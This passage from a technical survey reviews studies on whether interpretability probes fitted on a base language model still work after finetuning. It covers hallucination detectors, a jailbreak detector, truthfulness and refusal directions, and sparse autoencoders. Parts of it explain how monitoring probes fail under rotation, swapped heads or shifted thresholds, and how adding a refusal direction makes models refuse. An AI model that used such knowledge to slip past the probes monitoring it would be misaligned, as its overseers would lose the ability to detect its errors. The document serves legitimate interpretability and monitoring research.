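averaged over about 600 tests per model. If the needle has 10 tokens and a head gets credit for 9, it scores 0.9. This is an attention probe with no fitting, and Wu and colleagues ran it afresh on each model.

Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and they were largely the same heads in a base model and its variants. The variants included chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, trained with supervised finetuning and human feedback, and a Llama-2-7B with further pretraining on long texts. Head scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, and below 0.1 between models from different families. This is strong evidence that the role mostly stays with the same heads. However, a correlation of 0.8 leaves more than a third of the variance unshared, so individual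 heads may have gained or lost the role.

Wu and colleagues also masked these heads to test whether the models depend on them. Masking the top 50 lowered every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. In Mistral's chat version, masking retrieval heads also reduced performance on questions about news articles and on problems that the model solved by writing out its reasoning, but it made little difference when the model answered directly from memory. A retrieval score can thus remain a valid measure of copying and still be of little use for explaining how a model does some other task.

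### Old attention, new task

A head can also keep its attention pattern because the model learned a way around the new task instead of the task itself. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023; not the Jain of Jain and Wallace) created this situation deliberately in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small transformers, some with weights compiled directly from a program and others trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

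In the main task, the model first counted the letter "a" in a string, and finetuning then taught it to count "b". In some finetuning sets, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could keep counting "a" and add one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

In the compiled model, every token attended to "a". After finetuning on strings with the shortcut, attention still went to "a", although the model now had to report the number of "b"s. Attention shifted only when the strings had no shortcut and the learning rate was high enough. A probe that names the letter receiving the most attention would output "a" both before and after finetuning with the shortcut. That would correctly identify the letter the model counts, even though the user asked for the number of "b"s.

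Jain and colleagues ran three more tests for the wrapper on the models trained on the grammar. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count "a" and reduced the ability to count "b". A linear activation probe could often still read the number of "a"s from the residual stream. When they trained finetuned models to count "a" again, these generally learned faster than models that had previously learned only to count "b".

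They found something similar in small models that write children's stories. They finetuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In the version that best suppressed twists, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps of retraining. A model whose pretraining data had no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31%. The ability to write twists had apparently survived the first finetuning.

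### Tasks the model learns through finetuning

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies found continuity because they chose tasks the base model could already do. Their own experiments used five kinds of mathematical problem that pretrained models do poorly on, including addition, number sequences and least common multiples. They trained Pythia-1.4B on these with LoRA and used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each checkpoint, keeping the top 5% of edges.

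They counted how many components and edges joined or left the circuit between checkpoints, relative to its original size. On the three tasks in the main text, edges changed two to three times as much as components. New components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. So mostly the same heads and MLPs took part in the calculation, but with different connections.

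The way they count components exaggerates this contrast. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does, so if nine of a head's ten edges change, the count of changed edges rises by nine and the count of changed components stays the same. Still, knowing which edges changed seems useful. When Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank to the layers whose edges changed most, performance was 2.46% better on average than with ordinary LoRA of similar size.

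The circuits found before finetuning had a faithfulness of 77.52% for addition and subtraction and above 80% for the other tasks. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, whether right or wrong, and before finetuning the output was usually wrong. The change in edges is therefore partly due to the difference between computing a wrong answer and a right one.

An edge can change without changing attention. An attention probe on a head can directly detect changes only in the edges into that head's query or key, although a changed edge into its value may affect attention in later layers.

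Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, measured the influence of attention weights more directly. For each head, they multiplied the weights by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to them:

$$I = \sum_{t,s} A_{t,s}\,\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial A_{t,s}}.$$

This is the same kind of approximation as EAP, with zero in place of the corrupted weights. It estimates what would happen if the head attended to nothing. Because a softmax never produces all-zero weights, the measure is only a rough guide to influence and can't replace patching.

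Influence was concentrated in a few heads before finetuning and more evenly spread afterwards. Zhao and colleagues measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads have equal influence and close to 1 if a single head has nearly all of it. Across maths, coding and reasoning tasks, the coefficient fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama3-8B, from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma-7B and from 0.42 to 0.38 in OPT-6.7B. The heads that gained influence also differed more between tasks.

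They also found that finetuning on a new combination of skills can change the heads' influence in similar ways to finetuning on each skill separately. For example, the changes from finetuning on solving maths problems by writing code were close to a weighted sum of the changes from finetuning on maths and on code, which explained 97% of the variance. The influence patterns shifted early in training, after a small number of examples.

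### Heads that appear during reasoning training

Developers now often train models to write long solutions before they answer. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used EAP-IG to find the heads that become important during this training. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

They first compared a Qwen model with a version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The circuit kept about two thirds of its original heads and all of its original MLPs, and it gained many new heads. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a set of maths problems in two ways and mapped its circuits every 100 steps.

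| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning on written solutions | Many, about half of them by step 100. Most persisted, mainly in the middle and later layers. |
| Reinforcement learning (a method called GRPO) | Few at the end. Heads joined and left as the reward rose and fell. |

The final sets of heads overlapped little, although both runs started from the same model and used the same problems. Where the heads were located also varied with the base model. In Llama-3.2-1B, supervised finetuning added heads mostly in the early and middle layers.

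Park and colleagues use different inputs for the two circuits they compare. For the base model, the clean text is a typical base-model answer and the corrupted text is a reasoning model's answer. For the reasoning model, they swap the two. The circuits may therefore differ partly because one produces "To determine the..." and the other produces "Okay, so I have this problem". Some emergent heads could contribute more to style than to mathematics.

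They also tested the heads by zeroing the outputs of about 5 to 10 of them in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, AMC is an easier one, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
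| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base model only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base model only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, switching off the emergent heads lowered every score. But on GPQA and AMC, it lowered scores less than switching off heads found only in the base model's circuit. In the larger model, three of the four scores rose. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem, and scores vary between runs because the answers are sampled.

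Switching off about ten of the supervised run's emergent heads had a larger effect, cutting scores sharply on every benchmark, often to near zero. But switching off heads that Park and colleagues had linked to trivia questions also lowered the smaller DeepSeek-trained model's scores to zero on all four benchmarks. A collapse like this shows that a model depends on the heads, but doesn't show that they do mathematical reasoning.

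### Where attention changes and where it matters

Li and colleagues compared how much each layer's attention changes during finetuning with how much that layer matters. They fully finetuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. For every layer, they measured the average KL divergence between attention patterns before and after finetuning.

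The averages were higher in Llama-3.2-1B (about 7 to 10) than in Llama-2-7B (0 to 1). Li and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have richer features to reuse and so need to change less. Llama-2-7B made no more passes through the data than Llama-3.2-1B, but it received more updates because its batches were smaller, so shorter training is not an obvious alternative explanation. Still, the two models differ in more than size, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

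They ran EAP on the finetuned models to find which edges matter for each task. They made the corrupted inputs by masking the words that reveal the sentiment, the answer to the question, or the whole English sentence. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges, which on their own preserved at least 90% of performance in the settings they evaluated.

Because EAP is an approximation, they checked it with real patching. Replacing the signals on the top 400 edges with those from the corrupted input reduced performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%. EAP clearly picks out edges that matter more than average, but the random edges also mattered a lot.

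Changes in attention were spread across many layers, while EAP importance was concentrated in fewer, and the layers that changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues call the relation weak, but they show it in plots and don't report a correlation across layers, so it is hard to say how weak. A layer's importance also includes its MLP and its heads' values, so a layer may be important for reasons other than its attention patterns.

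They also looked at induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They identified these heads from their attention on repeated random sequences, then compared them with the attention heads on the top 400 edges. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, never exceeded 17%.

That percentage is hard to interpret because the sets differ greatly in size. In GPT-2 finetuned on one question-answering dataset, the reported counts imply that 19 of the 24 induction heads were among the important heads. But 109 of the model's 144 heads were important, so 24 heads chosen at random would include about 18 important ones. On one of the sentiment datasets, only 2 of the 24 induction heads were important, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Heads with the same type of attention pattern can therefore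 be important for one task and mostly unimportant for another.

Important edges also differed between datasets for the same task. For the two sentiment datasets, the top 400 edges overlapped by 8% to 17% in Llama-2-7B and by 34% to 45% in the other three models. When a model learned one task, it generally got worse at tasks of a different type, especially if the tasks shared many important edges. Li and colleagues reduced this decline in all nine cases they tried by freezing the shared components during finetuning. So a head that still matters after finetuning may now have a different function.

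The average change in attention is therefore a poor guide to whether an attention probe remains valid, because it can be small even when the heads that matter change a lot. If four heads in a layer of 32 each changed by 7 and the rest not at all, the layer's average would be 0.875, within the range that Li and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B. Even if no head's attention changed, the model could have learned a wrapper like the one in Jain and colleagues' counting task.

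A large average change across heads doesn't show that the probe has failed either. The changes may be in heads that the probe doesn't use or that the model doesn't need for the task. Even if the probed heads have changed, refitting the probe may be enough to repair it. To find out, researchers have to measure the change in the heads that the probe uses and run a causal test on those heads in both models.

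### Abilities from before finetuning and abilities learned in it

Much of the disagreement between these studies has to do with what the base models could already do. Before finetuning, Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance, and the models that Wu and colleagues tested could copy from long texts. In both cases, the heads kept their roles after finetuning. Wang and colleagues' models had to learn their tasks during finetuning, and their circuits changed much more.

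Jain and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence, because they varied the base model's ability while keeping the finetuning task the same. The model learned to count "b" properly if counting it had been common in pretraining, even when most finetuning strings allowed the shortcut, but relied on the shortcut if it had been rare. This complicates the idea that a finetuned model uses the same heads for old abilities and different heads for new ones. When a model lacks an ability, its attention may stay the same because it hasn't learned the task.

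Part of the disagreement also comes from what researchers emphasise. Prakash and colleagues stress that the old circuit survived, while Park and colleagues stress that new heads appeared. Yet similar shares of the original heads stayed in the circuit (75% and about two thirds, respectively), and both groups found many additional heads. Park and colleagues' base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, also had some ability at the task before they trained it, solving 56% of the problems on MATH, a standard benchmark. Prior ability makes the old heads more likely to stay in use, but new ones can still join them.

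Hou and colleagues' number task is closer to Wang and colleagues' problems than to the box task, because pretrained GPT-2 got every list wrong. The four models finetuned on the number task could have used different heads to find the second smallest number and still produced similar scores, since MechanisticProbe averages over heads. Pruning tests on all four models could have revealed such a difference.

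## Does a tool fitted on the base model work on the finetuned one?

Refitting a probe on every finetuned model takes labelled examples from each one. A frozen probe saves that work for anyone who monitors many versions of the same model. Whether the frozen probe still works depends partly on its input. Attention probes and activation probes are sensitive to different changes, including some that don't affect the model's behaviour.

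### Rotated vectors and swapped heads

Rotating the residual stream, with the weights adjusted to match, generally breaks a frozen activation probe but not a frozen attention probe. If a rotation matrix $R$ turns every vector $h$ into $Rh$, the query matrix becomes $W_Q R^\top$, and the query at position $t$ is

$$(W_Q R^\top)(R h_t) = W_Q h_t,$$

the same as before. The keys don't change either, so all the attention weights stay the same. (This leaves out the normalisation steps, whose effects we would first have to merge into the neighbouring matrices.)

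A frozen activation probe, however, computes $w \cdot Rh$ instead of $w \cdot h$. Suppose $w = (1, 0)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. A quarter turn changes $h$ to $(-1, 2)$, and the score falls from 2 to −1. If a positive score means a statement is true, the probe now labels the statement false, although the model's answer hasn't changed.

Swapping two heads in a layer leaves the residual stream unchanged, but a frozen attention probe that reads either head can fail. If head 5 gives the relevant token 0.9 of its attention and head 9 gives it 0.1, a frozen probe that reads head 5 gets 0.1 after the swap, while the average of the two heads stays at 0.5. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) designed a detector that such swaps can't affect.

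Swapping heads between layers changes what a model computes, because each layer works on the output of the one before. If finetuning moved a head's role to another layer, even a probe that averages over heads within each layer, as MechanisticProbe does, could fail.

A probe can ignore the order of heads without averaging them, for example by summing their squared weights. This sum is 0.82 for two heads that give a token 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.50 for two heads that both give it 0.5, although the average is 0.5 in both cases. A probe that uses the sum is therefore unaffected by swapped heads but can still detect differences between heads that an average hides.

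### Frozen attention probes

The best-known frozen attention probe detects hallucinations. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, supposed that a model is more likely to make something up if it attends to its own recent output and neglects the document in its prompt. For each head, they compute the average attention weight per token of the prompt, $\bar{A}_{\text{context}}$, and the average per token the model has generated so far, $\bar{A}_{\text{new}}$. The lookback ratio is

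$$\frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}.$$

If a head puts 60% of its attention on 100 prompt tokens and 40% on 20 new tokens, the average attention per token is 0.006 for the prompt and 0.02 for the new tokens. The ratio is the prompt average divided by the sum of the two averages, which is 0.23. If attention were spread evenly across all the tokens, the ratio would be 0.5.

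Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each generated token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a span of text and fitted a logistic regression on these averages to predict whether the span was accurate. They used GPT-4o to label 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions. They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random accurate span above a random hallucinated one, as a percentage (50 is chance).

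The first test was transfer between tasks on the same model. When fitted on question answering and tested on summaries, the attention probe scored 85.3 and an activation probe on layer 28 scored 83.6. In the other direction, the activation probe led 84.7 to 82.0. The attention probe had a clearer advantage when the probes had to score fixed windows of eight tokens, which could mix accurate and hallucinated text. It scored about 66 in both directions, while the activation probes stayed below 60.

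Chuang and colleagues then applied the classifier from the 7B model to Llama-2-13B-Chat. The larger model has 1,600 heads, with no obvious match between them and the 1,024 in the smaller one. They therefore fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's on the training examples, and passed its output to the frozen classifier. The regression needs attention from both models but no hallucination labels. These are the scores on the 13B model for spans with known boundaries:

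| Classifier fitted on | Tested on | Classifier from the 13B model | Classifier from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Summaries | 84.0 | 73.5 |
| Summaries | Question answering | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| Question answering | Question answering | 93.3 | 80.6 |

The transferred classifier scored well above chance but lost 6 to 13 points. With fixed-size windows it lost under 2 points, but the 13B model's own classifier scored only 60 to 64 there, which left less room for a drop.

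Without such a translation, an attention probe trained on one model would probably fail on an unrelated one. Bar-Shalom and colleagues computed lookback ratios for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The correlation between the two models' ratios across the 1,024 matching positions was 0.04. The head at layer 30, position 13 had a ratio near the maximum in one model and near zero in the other.

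The paper's detector, LEMON, works without matching heads between models, because its output does not depend on the order of heads within a layer. It is a neural network that treats each token as a node in a graph and each attention weight as part of a link between nodes. It is trained on labelled data from several language models and then applied unchanged to a new one. Across 16 models and six datasets on hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse), it beat the best alternative by up to 14 AUROC points. It also did better than a standard classifier applied after explicitly matching heads. LEMON reads the probabilities of the generated tokens as well as attention, so not all of its success is evidence about attention patterns.

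Neither study separately measures transfer from a base model to its finetuned version. Chuang and colleagues use two chat models of different sizes, and LEMON's main results combine transfer between many models. There appears to be no published test dedicated to transferring a frozen attention probe from a base model to its finetuned version.

Moving a probe from the base model to the finetuned one should be easier in one respect, because each head in the finetuned model started as the head with the same number in the base model. Retrieval heads, for instance, mostly keep their role through finetuning. A probe like Lookback Lens would then not need a regression to map one model's heads to the other's.

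A frozen probe could still fail on the finetuned model even if its AUROC is perfect, because AUROC measures only how the scores are ranked. Suppose accurate spans score 0.70 and hallucinated ones 0.40, and the probe flags everything below 0.50. If finetuning lowers all scores by 0.25, accurate spans still score higher than hallucinated ones, but the probe now flags every span. Anyone who uses a frozen probe to flag hallucinations has to check both its ranking and its threshold on the finetuned model.

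### Facts, truthfulness and refusal after post-training

Researchers have directly compared the activations of base models and their finetuned versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct model, which has been through all of Meta's post-training, and with a version that has had only supervised finetuning, on Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers.

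They first located where each model handles facts. They paired a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", with a true one, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and asked the model to judge the false one. To build a causal map, they patched in the residual-stream vector from the true statement at each token and layer, one at a time, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In both the base and the Instruct model, the vectors that mattered were at the city, the country and the last token.

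Across seven datasets, the base model's maps correlated with those of each post-trained version at 0.98 to 1.00. This is good evidence that the important locations stayed the same, but the correlations somewhat overstate the agreement because Du and colleagues first set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero. Locations that matter little in both models therefore count as identical. Individual locations still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

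The correlations for Mistral-7B were similar, with one exception. On negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, the correlation between the base model and its supervised finetuned version was −0.08. The finetuned version mostly answered "TRUE" to false statements, so patching could not reveal where it stored the facts. Comparing the internal maps of two models requires both to be able to do the task.

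Du and colleagues also patched vectors between the base and post-trained models. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but vectors from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. This is encouraging for a tool fitted on the base model, because the post-trained models can evidently still use the representations it was fitted to. But they have also developed new representations that it was not fitted to.

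The next test used a frozen activation probe. Du and colleagues subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones and used the resulting truthfulness direction as the weights of a classifier. They fitted the probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

| Test statements | Base probe on the base model | Refitted probe on Instruct | Frozen base probe on Instruct |
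|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The frozen probe was more accurate than the refitted one on three datasets and at most 2.3 points less accurate on the others. This is possible because both probes were tested on a kind of statement that they were not fitted on. On the cities dataset, the frozen probe was 15 points more accurate on the Instruct model than on the base model it was fitted on.

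The direction also passed a causal test, in which adding it to the residual stream or subtracting it could flip the model's answer. Du and colleagues measured the effect as the change in $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ divided by the largest possible change. For example, moving that difference from −0.8 to 0.7 is a change of 1.5 out of a possible 1.8, or 0.83. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90, within 0.04 of those of the Instruct model's own direction.

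The refusal direction transferred less well. Du and colleagues computed it in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, then added it while the model responded to harmless requests. The table shows how often each model refused these harmless requests.

| Direction added | Base model | Supervised finetuning only | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
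| From the supervised version | – | 100% | 98% |
| From Instruct | – | – | 100% |

The base model's direction worked fairly well on the supervised version and hardly at all on Instruct. Subtracting it also barely changed how often either post-trained model refused harmful requests. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Another possible reason for the poor transfer is that the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so there was less consistent refusal to compute a direction from. By contrast, the base model could already tell true statements from false ones.

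These are also tests of steering, which requires more of a direction than reading does. A direction that no longer makes a model refuse might still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector into many features at once, where a linear probe reads one direction. It computes a strength for each feature $i$,

$$f_i(h) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

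and then rebuilds the vector from the active features,

$$h \approx c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts the reading directions $e_i$, the writing directions $d_i$ and the constants to make the reconstruction accurate, while a penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for something a person can recognise, such as text inside a Python loop. Training takes a lot of compute, so reusing an autoencoder would save far more than reusing a probe.

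Du and colleagues mention earlier work in which autoencoders trained on a base model could reconstruct the activations of its instruction-tuned version. The 2024 study tested base and chat versions of three models by replacing a middle layer's vectors with their reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted text. The base model's autoencoder did almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B.

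The proposed explanation for Gemma is that its base and chat weights differ unusually much. A follow-up comparison is consistent with this. In a Mistral-7B finetuned on mathematics, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's, and the autoencoder transferred well. In a Gemma 2B finetuned on Python code, the similarity was 0.67, and the autoencoder failed.

Even on Mistral and Qwen, where the autoencoders worked, they could not reconstruct a few very long vectors in the model they weren't trained on. These vectors occurred mostly at the first token or at line breaks, and the main tests left them out. They make up less than 1% of all vectors, but the errors spread to later layers. For Mistral, training the base autoencoder on another 5 million tokens fixed this, compared with the 800 million used to train a new one.

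Comparing activations on a sample of text is therefore a quick first check, although a few pairs of models aren't enough to set a similarity threshold. A low cosine similarity also doesn't show what kind of change occurred, because rotating all the vectors would lower it without destroying any information.

### Probes built from example activations

If finetuning has mostly rotated or stretched the activations, we should be able to repair a probe without new labels. Leask and Al Moubayed write the direction of a linear activation probe as a weighted sum of the model's own activations, and find that as few as 10 activations are enough to maintain the probe's performance.

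Such a probe can change with the model because it is built from the model's activations on particular inputs. Suppose the direction $w = (1, 0)$ from the rotation example is the difference between the activations of two texts, $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. After the quarter turn, the same texts have the activations $(-1, 2)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the rebuilt direction is $(0, 1)$. It gives the first text a score of 2, the same as before the turn, while the frozen direction gives it −1.

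Leask and Al Moubayed's probes are unaffected by any affine transformation, which can stretch and shift the space as well as rotate it. They report that the structure of the activations changes less than other methods suggest, and that simple affine transformations explain why probes transfer poorly from base to finetuned models, but only partly and only in some cases. If finetuning changes which inputs lie close together, no affine transformation can undo that.

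### Carrying a probe through a map

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transformation directly. They run the same unlabelled prompts through a source model and a target model and record the residual-stream vector at each prompt's last token. Then they fit a linear map from the source's vectors to the target's with ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients. To transfer a probe, they apply the map to the vectors that define it and recompute the probe's direction from the mapped vectors.

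The tests covered all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One tool is a correctness direction for multiple-choice questions, computed from 50 labelled questions, which points from the average wrong answer to the right one. The prediction is the candidate answer furthest along this direction. The test questions came from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Another tool is a sentiment probe, the difference between the average vectors of 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

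For the correctness direction, they report the share of the target's own improvement that the carried tool achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

$E_0$ is the model's accuracy when it picks the answer it gives the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B gets 34% this way and 78% with its own direction. A carried direction that got 56% would have a recovery of 50%.

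| Unlabelled prompts used for the map | ARC recovery (%) | TruthfulQA recovery (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| 5,400 general questions | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| General questions and prompts from the task itself | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |

Sentiment probes trained on the target models themselves averaged 89.5%, so the best map caused no loss in performance. Random directions carried through the general map did no better than chance, so not just any mapped direction works.

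Recovery on ARC was only 16%, even though the general questions included 600 from ARC. Armstrong and colleagues explain that those prompts contained only the questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, so the map had not been fitted on vectors of that kind.

Their coverage score measures this problem. Let $\delta$ be the direction in the source model and $X$ the matrix of the source's vectors for the map's training prompts, with their mean subtracted. The score is

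$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta\, S_\lambda \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X.$$

We can split $\delta$ into components along the independent directions in which the training vectors vary. $S_\lambda$ multiplies each component by $s/(s + \lambda)$, where $s$ is the amount of variation along that direction. This factor is close to 1 when $s$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and 0 when the training vectors don't vary along that direction.

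Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a direction of length 1 has components 0.6 and 0.8. If the prompts have variation 99 along the first axis and none along the second, the components shrink to 0.594 and 0, and $c$ is about 0.59. If added prompts raise the variation along the second axis to 9, the second component shrinks only to 0.72, and $c$ rises to 0.93.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models correspond linearly, apart from random noise, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the target's expected own direction satisfies

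$$\sin\theta \le \kappa \sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With $c = 0.93$ and $\kappa = 1$, the two directions are at most about 21 degrees apart. With $\kappa = 3$, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't limit the angle between them.

Adding task prompts raised average coverage from 0.58 to 0.83 on ARC, from 0.64 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA and from 0.63 to 0.90 for sentiment. Across all model pairs, maps and random seeds, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for the correctness direction and 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Much of this correlation reflects the difference between good and bad sets of prompts. Within a given set, coverage mostly did not predict which pairs of models would transfer well.

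Armstrong and colleagues also tested four base models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. These are the average recoveries between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version, with sentiment now measured as recovery above chance:

| Tool | Direction of transfer | General map (%) | With task prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ARC | Base to instruction-tuned | 44 | 80 |
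| Correctness, ARC | Instruction-tuned to base | 34 | 92 |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | Base to instruction-tuned | 85 | 99 |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | Instruction-tuned to base | 98 | 101 |
| Sentiment | Base to instruction-tuned | 90 | 101 |
| Sentiment | Instruction-tuned to base | 107 | 97 |

With task prompts, tools carried over from the other model match or nearly match those fitted on the target model, except on ARC. Each average covers only four pairs (two for ARC when tools are carried to the base model) and a single random seed, so small differences mean little. Armstrong and colleagues left out refusal because base models don't refuse reliably, so their results don't settle why the refusal direction in Du and colleagues' experiment transferred poorly.

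They also didn't test a base model's direction on its instruction-tuned version without a map. That comparison would show whether the map is needed, and Du and colleagues' truthfulness results suggest that it sometimes isn't. Refitting is another option if a few labels are available. On ARC, a direction built from 10 labelled questions in the target model recovered 70%, while one carried through a map with 10 unlabelled questions added recovered 44%. With 200 unlabelled questions, the carried direction did as well as one built from about 25 labelled questions.

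The same kind of map can be fitted to data other than residual-stream vectors. Chuang and colleagues' regression between heads maps lookback ratios, and researchers could compute a coverage score for it in the same way. For an attention probe, the prompts would need to make attention in the relevant heads vary, for instance by including both accurate and hallucinated answers.

Coverage cannot, however, show that the finetuned model still encodes what the probe detects. The score comes from the source model's vectors, and the finetuned model affects it only through the choice of $\lambda$. Coverage could still be high even if finetuning had erased the difference between right and wrong answers from the finetuned model's activations. Detecting that loss requires running at least some labelled examples through the finetuned model.

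## Does the choice of finetuning method change what interpretability tools find?

Hou and colleagues' four versions of GPT-2 differed only in which parameters finetuning updated. The models people use also differ in training objective, data and the stage of training at which they learned a behaviour. Two large experiments from 2026 varied some of these factors in models with planted behaviours, so the researchers knew what a tool should find. The experiments mostly tested tools that read activations.

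### How models in use are finetuned

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages after pretraining. They often start with supervised finetuning on written answers, then use preference training, and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems.

A common method for the preference stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward function. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Let $\Delta^+$ be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer so far, and $\Delta^-$ the same for the rejected answer. The loss is

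$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, for example 0.05. At the start both changes are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred answer gains 10 and the rejected one loses 10, the loss falls to 0.313. If both gain 10, it stays at 0.693. DPO therefore gives the model no direct reward for learning what the two answers have in common, such as their style. Supervised finetuning on the preferred answer alone does reward that.

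Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The reasoning models in Park and colleagues' ablation tests were trained this way on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

Many people finetune models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. One server can therefore keep many adapters for the same base model in memory and run them at the same time. Anyone monitoring such a server with a probe has to handle many finetuned versions at once.

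### When LoRA learns as well as full finetuning

LoRA and full finetuning don't always produce equivalent models, so a probe tested on a model finetuned with one method may need a separate test on a model finetuned with the other. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of further pretraining in the other. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites that paper for the view that LoRA falls behind full finetuning on very large datasets, and examines when LoRA does keep up.

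Its experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each condition. On instruction and reasoning datasets of the size common in post-training, high-rank LoRA reached about the same loss as full finetuning in the same number of steps. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, apparently because they had run out of capacity. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full finetuning, regardless of rank.

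In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the reward carries, whereas a supervised example carries information in every token. If each attempt yields one bit, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

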